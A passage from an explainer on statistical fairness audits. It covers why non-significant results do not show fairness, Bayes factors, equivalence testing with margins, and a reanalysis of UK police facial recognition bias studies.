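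Observed power can't distinguish these explanations because it is just the p-value in another form. For a two-sided test based on the normal distribution at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of 50%. A p-value of 0.10 gives 38%, 0.30 gives 18% and 1 gives 5%. A non-significant result in such a test therefore has observed power below about 50%, whatever the size of the audit.

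The usual interpretation of high observed power as support for fairness also ranks non-significant results in the wrong order. Of two such results, the one with the lower p-value has the higher observed power, so the result with more evidence against fairness would count as the better evidence for it.

Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) accepts this criticism for a single non-significant result but defends other power calculations made after a study. A study's true power doesn't depend on when anyone calculates it, and researchers often plan new studies using equally uncertain estimates from old ones. In one example, with groups of 52 and 74 people, the observed effect implies 65% power, but the confidence interval for the effect allows anything from 6% to 99%. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by calculating power for a disparity chosen on other grounds,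 such as the smallest one a regulator would act on.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Like the weight of a verdict, it multiplies the earlier odds, but it uses the whole table and allows for many possible disparities. Before seeing the data, the auditor has to specify how plausible each disparity would be if the lender were unfair. These plausibilities are called the prior.

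Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016), in *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables*, explain a standard version for several sampling designs. If the design fixes the group sizes, it treats every approval rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under the unfair hypothesis, it also treats the two groups' rates as unrelated. For the higher income band, the calculation goes as follows:

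1. A fair lender has one approval rate for everyone. If all rates are equally likely, so are all totals from 0 to 20 loans, and the probability of 13 is 1/21. Given 13 loans, A gets exactly 8 with probability 14.6%. The probability of the table is 14.6% / 21 = 0.70%.
2. An unfair lender has a separate rate for each group. Each group is then equally likely to get any number of loans from 0 to 10, so the probability of the table is 1 / (11 × 11) = 0.83%.
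3. The Bayes factor is 0.70 / 0.83 = 0.84 in favour of fairness, which means slightly against it.

The factor for the lower band is the same. If the rates in the two bands are unrelated, the auditor can multiply the two factors to get 0.71, which means the data are 1.4 times as likely under unfairness as under fairness. On the scale that Jamil and colleagues use, a factor between 1 and 3 is only "anecdotal" evidence.

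#### How far can forty records favour fairness?

If the lender had treated the groups as equally as whole numbers allow, giving A 7 of the 13 loans in the higher band and 3 of the 7 in the lower band, the Bayes factor would have been 3.5 in favour of fairness. That is the strongest support any split of these loans could give, and it would raise a 50% prior probability of fairness to 78%.

The answer depends on the prior, so the table compares the standard prior with two others. One concentrates each group's approval rate around 50%, which makes gaps above 30 points unlikely. The other assumes that the odds ratio is the same in both bands and probably between 1/7 and 7, and it uses the exact test's probabilities.

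| Prior for an unfair lender | Actual loan table | Most equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Any rate equally likely | 1.4 for unfairness | 3.5 for fairness |
| Rates concentrated around 50% | 1.2 for unfairness | 1.4 for fairness |
| Same odds ratio in both bands | 2.1 for unfairness | 1.8 for fairness |

The standard prior gives fairness the most support because it assigns high probability to large gaps. Under this prior, about half of unfair lenders have a gap of more than 30 points in any given band, and an equal split is strong evidence against gaps that large. The second prior assigns more probability to smaller gaps, and forty records are hardly enough to distinguish lenders with those gaps from fair ones.

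Evidence for fairness also accumulates slowly. With the standard prior, a table of 20 people split equally over its four cells gives a Bayes factor of 2.0 in favour of independence. With 1,000 people, again split equally, the Bayes factor is still only 12.6. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, derive a similar limit for a prior that contains as much information as one observation. Support for the null hypothesis can't be much more than the square root of the effective sample size, so the limit is about 3 for a sample of 9, 10 for 100 and 30 for 900.

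The p-value alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the data support fairness. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) applied the standard Bayes factor to 43 null results from one medical journal. One trial compared death rates in two groups of about 5,000 patients, and another compared missed cancers in groups of 19 and 14. Both had p-values of about 0.9 without a continuity correction, but the Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 77.7 for the larger trial and 2.7 for the smaller one. Across all 43 results, sample size predicted the Bayes factor much better than the p-value did.

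#### When outcomes are rare

The standard prior can give absurd results when approvals are very rare or very common. If the lender had refused all forty applicants, neither band would be informative, and conventional tests would have no usable data. The standard Bayes factor would still be 33 in favour of fairness, which is "very strong" evidence on the usual scale. This happens because the prior treats the groups' approval rates as unrelated. Even after A's rate turns out to be close to zero, the prior for B's rate still covers the whole range from 0% to 100%, so an equally low rate for B counts as strong evidence that the rates are the same. The prior with one odds ratio gives a Bayes factor of exactly 1, which means no evidence either way.

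Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, found the same problem in real trials. In a large aspirin trial, 26 of 11,034 people on placebo had fatal heart attacks, compared with 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. The standard prior gives a Bayes factor of 19.8 in favour of no effect, while a normal prior on the log odds ratio gives one of 5.4 in favour of an effect. Dablander and colleagues recommend the second prior because knowing one group's rate usually helps predict the other's.

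An auditor studying rare errors should therefore be suspicious of strong Bayesian support for fairness under the standard prior. Reporting the result under several priors or giving an interval for the disparity would reveal the problem. For the trials that Dablander and colleagues reanalysed, the two priors gave very similar credible intervals even where the Bayes factors conflicted.

### Links that disappear from causal graphs

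Many causal discovery programs, as described earlier, treat a non-rejection as a finding of independence and leave out the link between the two variables.

*A New Hybrid Method for Bayesian Network Learning With Dependency Constraints* describes a program that treats a rejection as evidence of dependence but "draw[s] no conclusion from failure to reject". The program then searches the graphs that allow for all the detected dependences for the one with the best score for fit and simplicity. Schulte, Frigo and colleagues treat the two results differently because, in small and medium samples, a rejection is much more reliable than a non-rejection. In the exact test on the loan table, for example, a rejection would have favoured the 30-point gap by about 20 to 1, while a non-rejection favours fairness by only 1.66 to 1.

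In simulations, this rule brought the graphs closer to the true ones, mainly with ten or fewer variables and 1,000 to 2,000 cases. A missing link still doesn't prove independence, because the search can leave out a dependence that no test detected.

In *Incorporating Type II Error Probabilities from Independence Tests into Score-Based Learning*, Brenner and Sontag (2015) let a program treat a weak association as evidence against a link between two variables, with a weight that depends on how informative the data are. The program first sets a minimum strength of dependence. It then calculates β, the probability that variables with that much dependence would produce an association as weak as the observed one or weaker. A graph without the link gets a bonus of −log β, which is large only if dependence of that strength would seldom produce such a weak association.

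The same idea works for the loan table, with a 30-point gap as the minimum and A's total as the measure of association. A lender with that gap gives A 13 loans or fewer 59% of the time, so β is 59% and the bonus for deleting the link would be only 0.5. If A had received 10 loans, β would be 3.4% and the bonus would be 3.4. A program that deletes links after any non-rejection would delete the link in both cases.

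Brenner and Sontag also argue that wrongly omitting a link is worse than adding an unnecessary one, because it means assuming an independence that doesn't exist, while an unnecessary link allows for dependence without requiring it.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

There is a case for presuming a system fair after a non-significant result, even if the result isn't strong evidence of fairness. A firm that is falsely accused can lose customers and face legal fees, and may abandon a system that treated people well. When the data are inconclusive, some party has to bear the burden of proof, and in many areas of law it falls on the accuser. If every small disparity required an explanation, fair firms would constantly have to defend disparities that arose by chance.

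These are good reasons for a default, but a default is a rule for acting when the answer is unknown. Suppose a regulator considers a false accusation four times as harmful as missing a 10-point gap. To minimise expected harm, it should accuse a lender only if the probability of unfairness exceeds 80%. After a non-significant audit with 50 people per group and even prior odds, that probability is 47%, so the regulator should not accuse. A significant result would have raised it only to 77%, which is still below the threshold.

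Suppose a public agency is deciding whether to buy the same lender's algorithm, and considers approving an unfair system four times as harmful as turning down a fair one. It should buy only if the probability of unfairness is below 20%. The probability here is not that low, so it should refuse. Both decisions are reasonable given the same evidence, but neither establishes whether the lender is fair.

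Altman and Bland similarly say that in medicine it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction when public health may be at risk. Hoenig and Heisey likewise argue that in regulation, it is often more important to avoid wrongly concluding that there is no difference than to avoid the opposite error. They add that many researchers don't realise that choosing a null hypothesis also decides who bears the burden of proof.

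Presuming fairness also gives whoever holds the data an incentive to test small samples. A lender with a 10-point gap has an 83% chance of a non-significant result with 50 people per group and a 20% chance with 385. If it can audit 50 people per group up to three times and publish the first non-significant result, it has a 99.5% chance of getting one. The lender can do this without falsifying any records, and outsiders who suspect a disparity usually can't collect the missing data themselves.

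Courts can reward the same behaviour. Gastwirth and Mehta credit Gastwirth and Wang (1987) with criticising courts for preferring a non-significant result from a test with no power to a significant result from a powerful one. Gastwirth and Mehta add that judges tend to assess sample sizes by intuition, without asking how the sample size affects the test. The preference is a mistake because the test with no power contributes no evidence. A test that can never reject has a size and a power of zero, so its non-rejection has a weight of exactly 1. A rejection from a test with 5% size and 80% power favours unfairness by 16 to 1, and adding the non-rejection leaves that ratio unchanged.

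A regulator can presume that a system is fair when judging an accusation, yet require more than a non-significant result before certifying it. It can require a minimum sample size and publication of every audit, or it can put the burden of proof on the firm by requiring an equivalence test, which a firm with too little data will usually fail.

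## What did British tests of police facial recognition show about bias?

British police forces have used non-significant results to argue that their facial recognition systems are unbiased. In live facial recognition, a camera films passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software scores the similarity of each pair of faces and alerts officers if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A false alert can lead officers to stop someone who isn't on the list. Equalised odds requires both the rate of false alerts and the rate at which the system recognises people on the list to be the same in every group.

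### The 2023 trial

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC Neoface software used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets joined the crowds at five live police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times, and the NPL then replayed video of the roughly 4,000 passes through the software.

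To count false alerts, the NPL used a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs of people other than the volunteers. It contained equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and White people. The Met's real watchlists had all been smaller than 10,000, but a larger list produces more false alerts and so provides more data for comparing the groups. To measure recognition, the NPL added the volunteers' own photographs to the list.

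Mansfield counted the system as equitable if performance was identical in all groups, if the variation between groups was not statistically significant, or if the variation did not matter in practice. Under the second criterion, failing to reject the hypothesis of equal performance counts as a finding of fairness. The NPL tested at the 5% level and did not correct for multiple tests.

### False alerts by ethnicity

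The NPL tested the software twice at its default threshold of 0.60, the second time with looser rules about which faces to process. The table shows how many volunteers had at least one false alert and excludes people of mixed or other ethnicity.

| Threshold | Asian (98 people) | Black (111) | White (170) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
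| 0.60, first settings | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 0.60, second settings | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | Below 0.001 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | Below 0.001 |

The counts are the NPL's. The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, extended to three groups and applied to those counts.

At a threshold of 0.56, 20% of Black volunteers had a false alert, compared with 8% of Asian and 2% of White volunteers. Mansfield reported that this imbalance was significant (p < 0.01) but that the imbalances at 0.60 and 0.62 were not. However, the exact test rejects equality at 0.60 under both settings. Mansfield names the test used for recognition rates but not the one used for false alerts, so it is unclear why the two results differ.

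An auditor could also compare White volunteers with everyone else in the table. Under the second settings, 0 of 170 White volunteers and 7 of 209 others had false alerts, and Fisher's two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.018. That p-value deserves less weight, because the auditor would be choosing this grouping after seeing that only the White volunteers had no false alerts. Comparing only Black and White volunteers gives a p-value of 0.06, the lowest possible with three people who had false alerts, so this comparison could not have reached significance. Under the first settings, four Black volunteers and no White volunteers had false alerts, and the same comparison gives a p-value of 0.024.

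The three-group test is the fairest of these because the NPL chose the three groups before the trial. But the NPL also compared sexes and age groups, and multiplying the p-value of 0.017 by three to allow for this gives about 0.05, right at the limit. The results at a threshold of 0.60 are therefore moderate evidence of unequal false alert rates. The results at lower thresholds also suggest unequal rates and include more data, but they aren't independent evidence because they come from the same volunteers and videos.

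The imbalance by age was more extreme. Under the second settings, all seven people with false alerts were aged 21 to 30, a group that made up about a quarter of the volunteers. If age made no difference, the probability that all seven would be in the same age group, out of four, is about 0.0002. Mansfield nevertheless concluded that false alerts were equitable by age at 0.60. Age and ethnicity may overlap among these seven people, so the two imbalances could have a common cause.

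The trial had little power at the higher thresholds. If 1% of White people and 3% of Black people would have a false alert, Fisher's test with 170 White and 111 Black volunteers would detect the difference in only about 17% of trials. At a threshold of 0.62, where one person had false alerts, the lowest possible p-value for the three groups is 0.26. At 0.64, nobody had a false alert, so there was nothing to test. With so few false alerts, the test could not have rejected equality at either threshold, so these results don't support a claim of equality.

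### Ten passes by the same person

These calculations count people rather than passes, because passes by the same person aren't independent. Someone who looks like a person on the watchlist will still look like that person on the next pass. The twelve false alerts at 0.60 under the second settings came from seven volunteers, and both false alerts at 0.62 came from one volunteer. When the NPL searched with still photographs, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different people.

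Recognition rates show how much information repeated passes by the same person add. The software recognised volunteers other than Black women on 90% of their passes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between people. If each pass had independently had a 90% chance of recognition, the standard deviation over ten passes would have been 9.5 points. The variance was therefore about 4.4 times what independent passes would give.

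In general, if each person makes m passes and the correlation between two passes by the same person is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than with independent passes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With ten passes per volunteer and a factor of 4.4, ρ is about 0.38. The 4,000 passes therefore provide about as much information as 900 passes by 900 different people. If each volunteer had made 100 passes instead of ten, that equivalent number would have risen only to about 1,050.

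#### Recognition of Black women

For recognition, Mansfield handled this correctly by calculating each volunteer's own rate and comparing the group averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different amounts of variation. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and the other volunteers on 90%. The p-value was 0.051, so Mansfield classed the gap as non-significant and the system as equitable. Treating the passes as independent would have given a p-value far below 0.001.

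The standard error of the gap was about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 14 points. The result is compatible with equal recognition, but also with a system that misses Black women more than twice as often as other people. With this standard error, the trial had at least 80% power only if the true gap was about 10 points or more.

There is reason to discount the 0.051 because Black women had the lowest rate of six groups defined by ethnicity and sex, and the lowest of six will often look unusual by chance. This weakens the evidence for a gap but doesn't narrow the interval.

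The trial also shows why an auditor might condition on the deployment. The software recognised volunteers under 21 less often than older ones (84% against 90%, p = 0.037). But most of the young volunteers attended on 16 July, when the street was busiest. That day, the software recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of passes and taller people on 91%, probably because other pedestrians hid the shorter ones. Mansfield attributes the age gap to a combination of age, height and crowding. Comparing groups within each deployment would help separate these causes, but with five deployments and 60 Black women, most strata would be small.

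For searches with still photographs, the NPL reported no difference in accuracy between demographic groups, because the software returned the right person as the top match every time. However, the volunteers' photographs were recent and of good quality. Mansfield cautions that results may be worse with poorer images, and a disparity could then appear.

### Are false alerts rare, or are they equal?

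A police summary of the trial, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), reported that some settings produced no statistically significant differences between groups. The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) reported that the Met had gone further by August 2025, describing its use of the technology as, in effect, free of bias.

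Pete Fussey, a professor who had led an independent review of police facial recognition, objected that the trial didn't support the Met's conclusions. He said they rested on "just seven false matches", too few for general claims about a system that had scanned millions of Londoners. He also argued that the NPL hadn't adequately tested the settings at which the Met claimed there was no bias.

Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of intelligence, replied that the force was following the findings of a world-renowned organisation. The Met had raised its threshold to 0.64, where, Chiswick said, "there is no statistically significant bias". That is true, but the test produced no false alerts at that threshold, so it could not have shown a significant difference in false alerts, whatever the system's true rates.

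Fussey's central objection is therefore right, but two details need correcting. The seven were people, who had twelve false alerts between them. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* notes that the NPL did run the software at 0.64. It found no false alerts at that setting, which helps show how common they are but not how they are distributed between groups. Fussey could also have gone further, because the exact test suggests that the seven people are some evidence of unequal rates at 0.60.

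The dispute mixes two claims. Good evidence supports the first, that false alerts are rare at the Met's threshold. None occurred in 4,000 passes against a watchlist about 18 times as large as any the Met had used. The Guardian reported 26 false matches in 2024 and eight in 2025 up to late August, and the Met put its false alert rate at one in 33,000.

Raising the threshold doesn't establish the second claim, that false alerts are equally common in every group. A higher threshold lowers every group's false alert rate, but one group's rate can remain several times another's. Mansfield estimated the rates at a threshold of 0.60 for a watchlist of 10,000 that reflected the people the Met arrests. They were about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, but below 1 in 10,000 for Asian women and for White people of either sex. These estimates are highly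 uncertain because they rest on very few matches, but they show that rates can differ greatly between groups even when the overall rate is low.

The Met could still defend the system under Mansfield's third criterion by arguing that the disparity is inconsequential, because an unequal rate harms few people if false alerts are rare. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how many people the police scan. At one false alert per 33,000 faces, scanning ten million faces would produce about 300 false alerts, and most of them could still fall on one group.

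The Met's records could test equality better than the trial did, because they include 34 false matches, whereas the trial had seven affected volunteers. To use the records, an auditor would need to know the ethnicity of those 34 people and the composition of the crowds and watchlists.

### The national database

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) later found a clear disparity using almost the same volunteers. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database for people in photographs and video stills. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,914 searches the person wasn't in the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The table shows how often these searches produced a false match.

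| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the differences between ethnic groups were highly significant (p < 0.001), and so was the difference between Black women and Black men, whose rate was 0.4%. About 400 volunteers are therefore enough to reveal a disparity if it is large and false matches are common. The NPL tested false matches at 0.80 because the variation was large enough to observe. At 0.85, it judged the variation too small to assess as significant. An auditor who tested only at 0.85 and passed any system without a significant difference would have cleared this one.

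In these searches, police have a photograph of an unknown person, and false matches instead affect people in the database whom the software wrongly suggests as candidates. Candidates usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph, so their ethnicity also depends on whose photographs the police submit. The NPL calculated that the mix of photographs can affect the ethnic balance of candidates more than the software's bias does.

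The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledged that, in limited circumstances, the software is more likely to include some groups wrongly in its results, but added that trained staff check every match. Police search roughly 19 million custody images about 25,000 times a month, and that collection is about 100 times as large as the NPL's. A larger database offers more chances of a false match at any threshold, so although the test produced no false matches at 0.90, police searches still could.

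The Home Office added that it had procured a new algorithm with settings at which there is "no significant demographic variation in performance". On the same day, it published another *Summary* (2025), about an Idemia algorithm for a planned national face-matching service. The NPL had tested that algorithm in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). In the trade press, Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* left out the word "significant" and reported that the NPL had found no differences in performance between groups.

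### Two studies of the Essex system

Two research teams tested the live facial recognition software that Essex Police uses, which is made by the company Corsight. In the first test, in February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras. At the force's threshold of 55 out of 100, the system recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised Black people significantly more often than others. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the deployments, puts the gap between Black and White people at about 10 percentage points.

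This disparity runs in the opposite direction from the one for Black women in the 2023 trial. Higher accuracy for Black people can also be unfair, because Black people on a watchlist are then more likely to be caught than White people on the same list. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, made this point in Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

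Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025. Jennings links the pause to three false alerts in the previous nine days and also lists it among the force's responses to the Cambridge findings. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the Cambridge study as the reason.

#### The NPL's test

For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) replayed the 2022 videos of 401 volunteers, with just under 4,000 passes, against a watchlist of 180,000. At a threshold of 55, there were seven false alerts from three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The p-value for ethnicity was 0.24. The NPL wrote that the number of alerts was "too low to reveal demographic variation", yet it classed the system as equitable at this threshold because the variation wasn't significant.

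Counting passes instead of people would be misleading here, because the published rates imply that the Black woman accounted for five of the seven alerts. Black volunteers had false alerts on six of about 1,110 passes and White volunteers on none of about 1,680. Fisher's test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.004, but it assumes that the passes are independent. When people are counted instead, 2 of 111 Black volunteers and 0 of 168 White volunteers had false alerts, and the p-value is 0.16.

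At a threshold of 50, ten people had 21 false alerts, and the variation was significant. The rates were 1.71% for Black volunteers, 0.20% for Asian volunteers and zero for White volunteers. The NPL classed the system as not equitable at this threshold with a watchlist of 18,000, because the expected rate for Black women exceeded the police guideline of 1 in 1,000. At 55, the rates were 0.54%, 0.10% and zero, so the order of the groups was the same. The verdict changed because there were fewer false alerts to analyse, and the results give little reason to think the groups' relative rates had become equal.

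#### Did the studies disagree about recognition?

At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of White volunteers in the NPL's test. The differences between the three ethnic groups weren't statistically significant (p = 0.23). An Essex Police spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the first study had indicated a potential bias in positive identifications, while the second had suggested there was no statistically relevant bias.

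The two studies are compatible with the same underlying disparity, although only Cambridge's result was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the NPL's 3.2-point gap runs from about −1 to +7 points, which excludes Cambridge's 10 points. But the Cambridge test was much harder for the software, and gaps in percentage points tend to shrink as rates approach 100%. If the Cambridge rates were 58% for Black people and 48% for White people, the odds of recognition would be 1.5 times as high for Black people. The same odds ratio in the NPL's test would produce a gap of about 4 points, close to the observed 3.2.

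The NPL's non-significant result also depended on the choice of test. Of the six groups defined by ethnicity and sex, the system recognised Black men most often (94.3%) and White men least often (86.5%). An analysis of variance, which tests for differences among several averages, gave a p-value of 0.15 across all six groups. Comparing only Black and White men gives about 0.002. That pair has the largest gap of the 15 possible pairs, but multiplying the p-value by 15 to correct for this still gives about 0.04. The deployment day may explain part of the gap, because more Black volunteers attended on 28 July, when recognition was highest for everyone.

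#### How the force used the results

Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* accurately reported the NPL's findings as differences that weren't statistically significant. Essex Police went further and said it was confident that a threshold of 55 "delivers an equitable policing response". It acknowledged that both studies had found Black men were recognised at a higher rate, and that only Cambridge had found the difference significant. Its ethics committee had advised it not to favour either report.

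The force wrote that neither study had found evidence of disproportionate false identification. However, Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the Cambridge researchers' finding that four of six false identifications involved Black people, who accounted for 536 of 2,251 observations (24%). The researchers considered the imbalance unlikely to be due to chance alone but called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. If the six identifications involved six different people, the probability of at least four being Black by chance is about 3%, but the evidence is weaker if several involved the same person.

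The force's operational records are much stronger evidence that false alerts are rare. Jennings counts four in 76 deployments and about 2.6 million faces, or one in 650,000. Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reported a company announcement of no false matches in the next 353,000 faces. At the earlier rate, there would be a 58% chance of no false alerts in that many faces, so the result doesn't show that the software has improved. Four false alerts are also too few to establish that the system treats ethnic groups equally.

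## What would it take to show that a system is fair enough?

A large enough sample can show that a disparity is smaller than some tolerated amount, though no sample can show that it is exactly zero. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the disparity is too large, so a system passes only if the data reject it. With approval rates near 50%, an auditor needs about 430 people per group to have a good chance of ruling out a 10-point gap.

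### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann introduced the standard procedure in the 1980s for drug regulation, to show that two medicines are equivalent and not merely that nobody had found a difference. For a lender it works like this:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, the smallest gap that would be unacceptable. Suppose it is 10 points.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the true gap is at least 10 points, in either direction.
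3. Test the claim that A's approval rate is at least 10 points above B's, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.
4. Test the claim that B's rate is at least 10 points above A's in the same way.
5. If both tests reject, conclude that the gap is below 10 points.

The auditor can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval, which is the observed gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. The lender passes if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that the two methods agree for a test based on averages.

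The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the lender has to pass both. If A's true rate is 10 points above B's, the lender can pass only if the test in step 3 wrongly rejects, which happens at most 5% of the time.

This protection depends on a sound interval. If ten people from each group apply and all twenty get loans, the Wald method described earlier gives an interval of zero width, so the lender passes however small the margin is. Combining Wilson intervals for the two rates gives a more sensible interval of −21 to +21 percentage points.

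### How many people does a pass take?

If the groups' true approval rates are equal, the sample size for an 80% chance of passing is

n per group = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin².

Here 8.56 is the square of 1.645 + 1.28. The 1.645 is the cut-off for each one-sided test, and the 1.28 gives each test a 90% chance of rejecting, so that both reject 80% of the time. For a lender that approves half of each group, a 10-point margin requires 8.56 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 430 people per group, slightly more than the 385 an ordinary test needs to detect a 10-point gap.

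A lender with a small, tolerable gap needs more people to pass:

| True gap | People per group, 5-point margin | People per group, 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,700 | 430 |
| 2 points | 3,400 | 500 |
| 5 points | No sample is large enough | 1,200 |

A small audit can find identical approval rates and still not show that a system is fair enough. With 50 people per group and approval rates of 50% in both, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +16 points. If the largest acceptable difference is 10 points, the whole interval has to fit between −10 and +10, which takes roughly 135 people per group even when the rates are identical.

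### Pass, fail or insufficient information

If we ignore the income bands, the 90% interval for the loan table runs from 4 to 51 points in favour of A. The lender fails the equivalence test at a 10-point margin because the interval extends far beyond 10. But the ordinary tests within income bands didn't reject fairness. The forty records therefore don't show that the lender is fair enough or that it is unfair.

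Under Huang and Hooker's rule, a system passes if the interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "Insufficient Information", which doesn't count as a pass. The table applies this rule with a 10-point margin.

| People per group | Observed gap | 90% interval | Ordinary test rejects equality? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the loan table) | 30 points | 4 to 51 | No | Insufficient information |
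| 200 | 12 points | 4 to 20 | Yes | Insufficient information |
| 500 | 20 points | 15 to 25 | Yes | Fail |
| 1,000 | 1 point | −3 to 5 | No | Pass |
| 5,000 | 3 points | 1 to 5 | Yes | Pass |

The audit with 5,000 people per group passes here even though its gap is statistically significant. It would not pass under the power-based rule that Hoenig and Heisey criticised.

Collecting more data usually leads to a verdict, but not when a lender's true gap equals the margin. Such a lender passes 5% of large audits, fails 5% and gets no verdict in the other 90%.

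Some tests that allow a tolerance can't show that a system is fair. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), the null hypothesis is that the disparity is within the tolerance. Rejecting it certifies a violation, so the test limits false accusations but can't certify compliance. The paper also offers a more sensitive version for early warnings, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms when the disparity is near the tolerance. Singh and colleagues recommend the same kind of null hypothesis for outside auditors, but suggest that a firm checking its own model might swap the hypotheses so that it can conclude the model is fair.

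### Who sets the margin?

A pass at a 10-point margin means little to someone who considers 5 points unacceptable. A firm benefits from a generous margin, so there is a good case for letting a regulator set it. Huang and Hooker take their margins from existing guidance. Colorado's draft insurance rules use a price gap of 5%, and the four-fifths rule uses a ratio of 0.80. In their analysis, an insurer passes only if it meets both standards. Premiums in the Illinois data averaged about $370, so a 5% margin is about $19. The smallest adjusted gap was $34, and all 34 insurers failed.

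The limit on acceptable inequality could also come from existing practice. Singh and colleagues suggest measuring how unequal decisions were before the system came into use, such as under standard care in a hospital, and tolerating that much inequality. This shows whether the system made decisions more unequal, but if the old decisions were badly unfair, equally unfair new ones would pass.

A margin should not depend on how much data the auditor has, because a firm could then loosen the standard by collecting fewer records. For tests that compare whole distributions, *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) proposes choosing the margin that gives the test a desired power. That approach would give smaller samples wider margins, and an audit of loan approvals with 50 people per group would have a margin of 29 percentage points for 80% power.

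Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that analysts should stop fixing margins in advance, because they are so hard to justify, and should instead report the smallest margin the data support. For the loan table, that is 51 points. This margin is a bound that exceeds the true gap in at least 95% of audits, and each reader can compare it with their own tolerance. Critics have objected that this isn't a test, because every dataset passes at a margin chosen this way. Koobs and Koning reply that the bound is more useful for decisions, though they accept that a fixed margin suits a decision that depends only on whether the effect crosses a threshold. Licensing a system is often such a decision, so a regulator could fix a margin for the verdict and still publish the bound for everyone else.

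#### Points or ratios

The margin can be a difference or a ratio, and the choice matters a great deal for rare outcomes. If 1% of one group and 0.01% of another suffer a false alert, the difference is less than 1 percentage point, but the first group's rate is 100 times the second's. A ratio margin would catch this disparity but requires a lot of data. To have 80% power to show that the ratio of two equal rates lies between 0.80 and 1.25, an auditor needs about 340 people per group if the rates are 50%, 3,100 if they are 10% and 34,000 if they are 1%.

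### Passing on average, failing in one stratum

With stratified data, an auditor can test the average gap within strata or test every stratum separately. The Berkeley admissions data show how different the results can be. The table gives women's admission rate minus men's, tested against a 10-point margin.

| Department | Gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20.3 | 13.7 to 27.0 | Fail |
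| B | +5.0 | −10.7 to 20.7 | Insufficient information |
| C | −2.9 | −8.3 to 2.6 | Pass |
| D | +1.8 | −3.7 to 7.4 | Pass |
| E | −3.8 | −10.2 to 2.6 | Insufficient information |
| F | +1.1 | −1.9 to 4.2 | Pass |
| Weighted average | +1.8 | −0.6 to 4.2 | Pass |

The average would pass even at a 5-point margin, although department A has a gap of 20 points. Like the CMH test, the average gives little weight to department A and lets gaps in opposite directions cancel.

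Department F passes mainly because it admitted so small a share of its applicants. Its admission rates were 6% and 7%, so a 10-point gap was hardly possible. Women's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 191% of men's, a range too wide to show whether the department meets the four-fifths standard.

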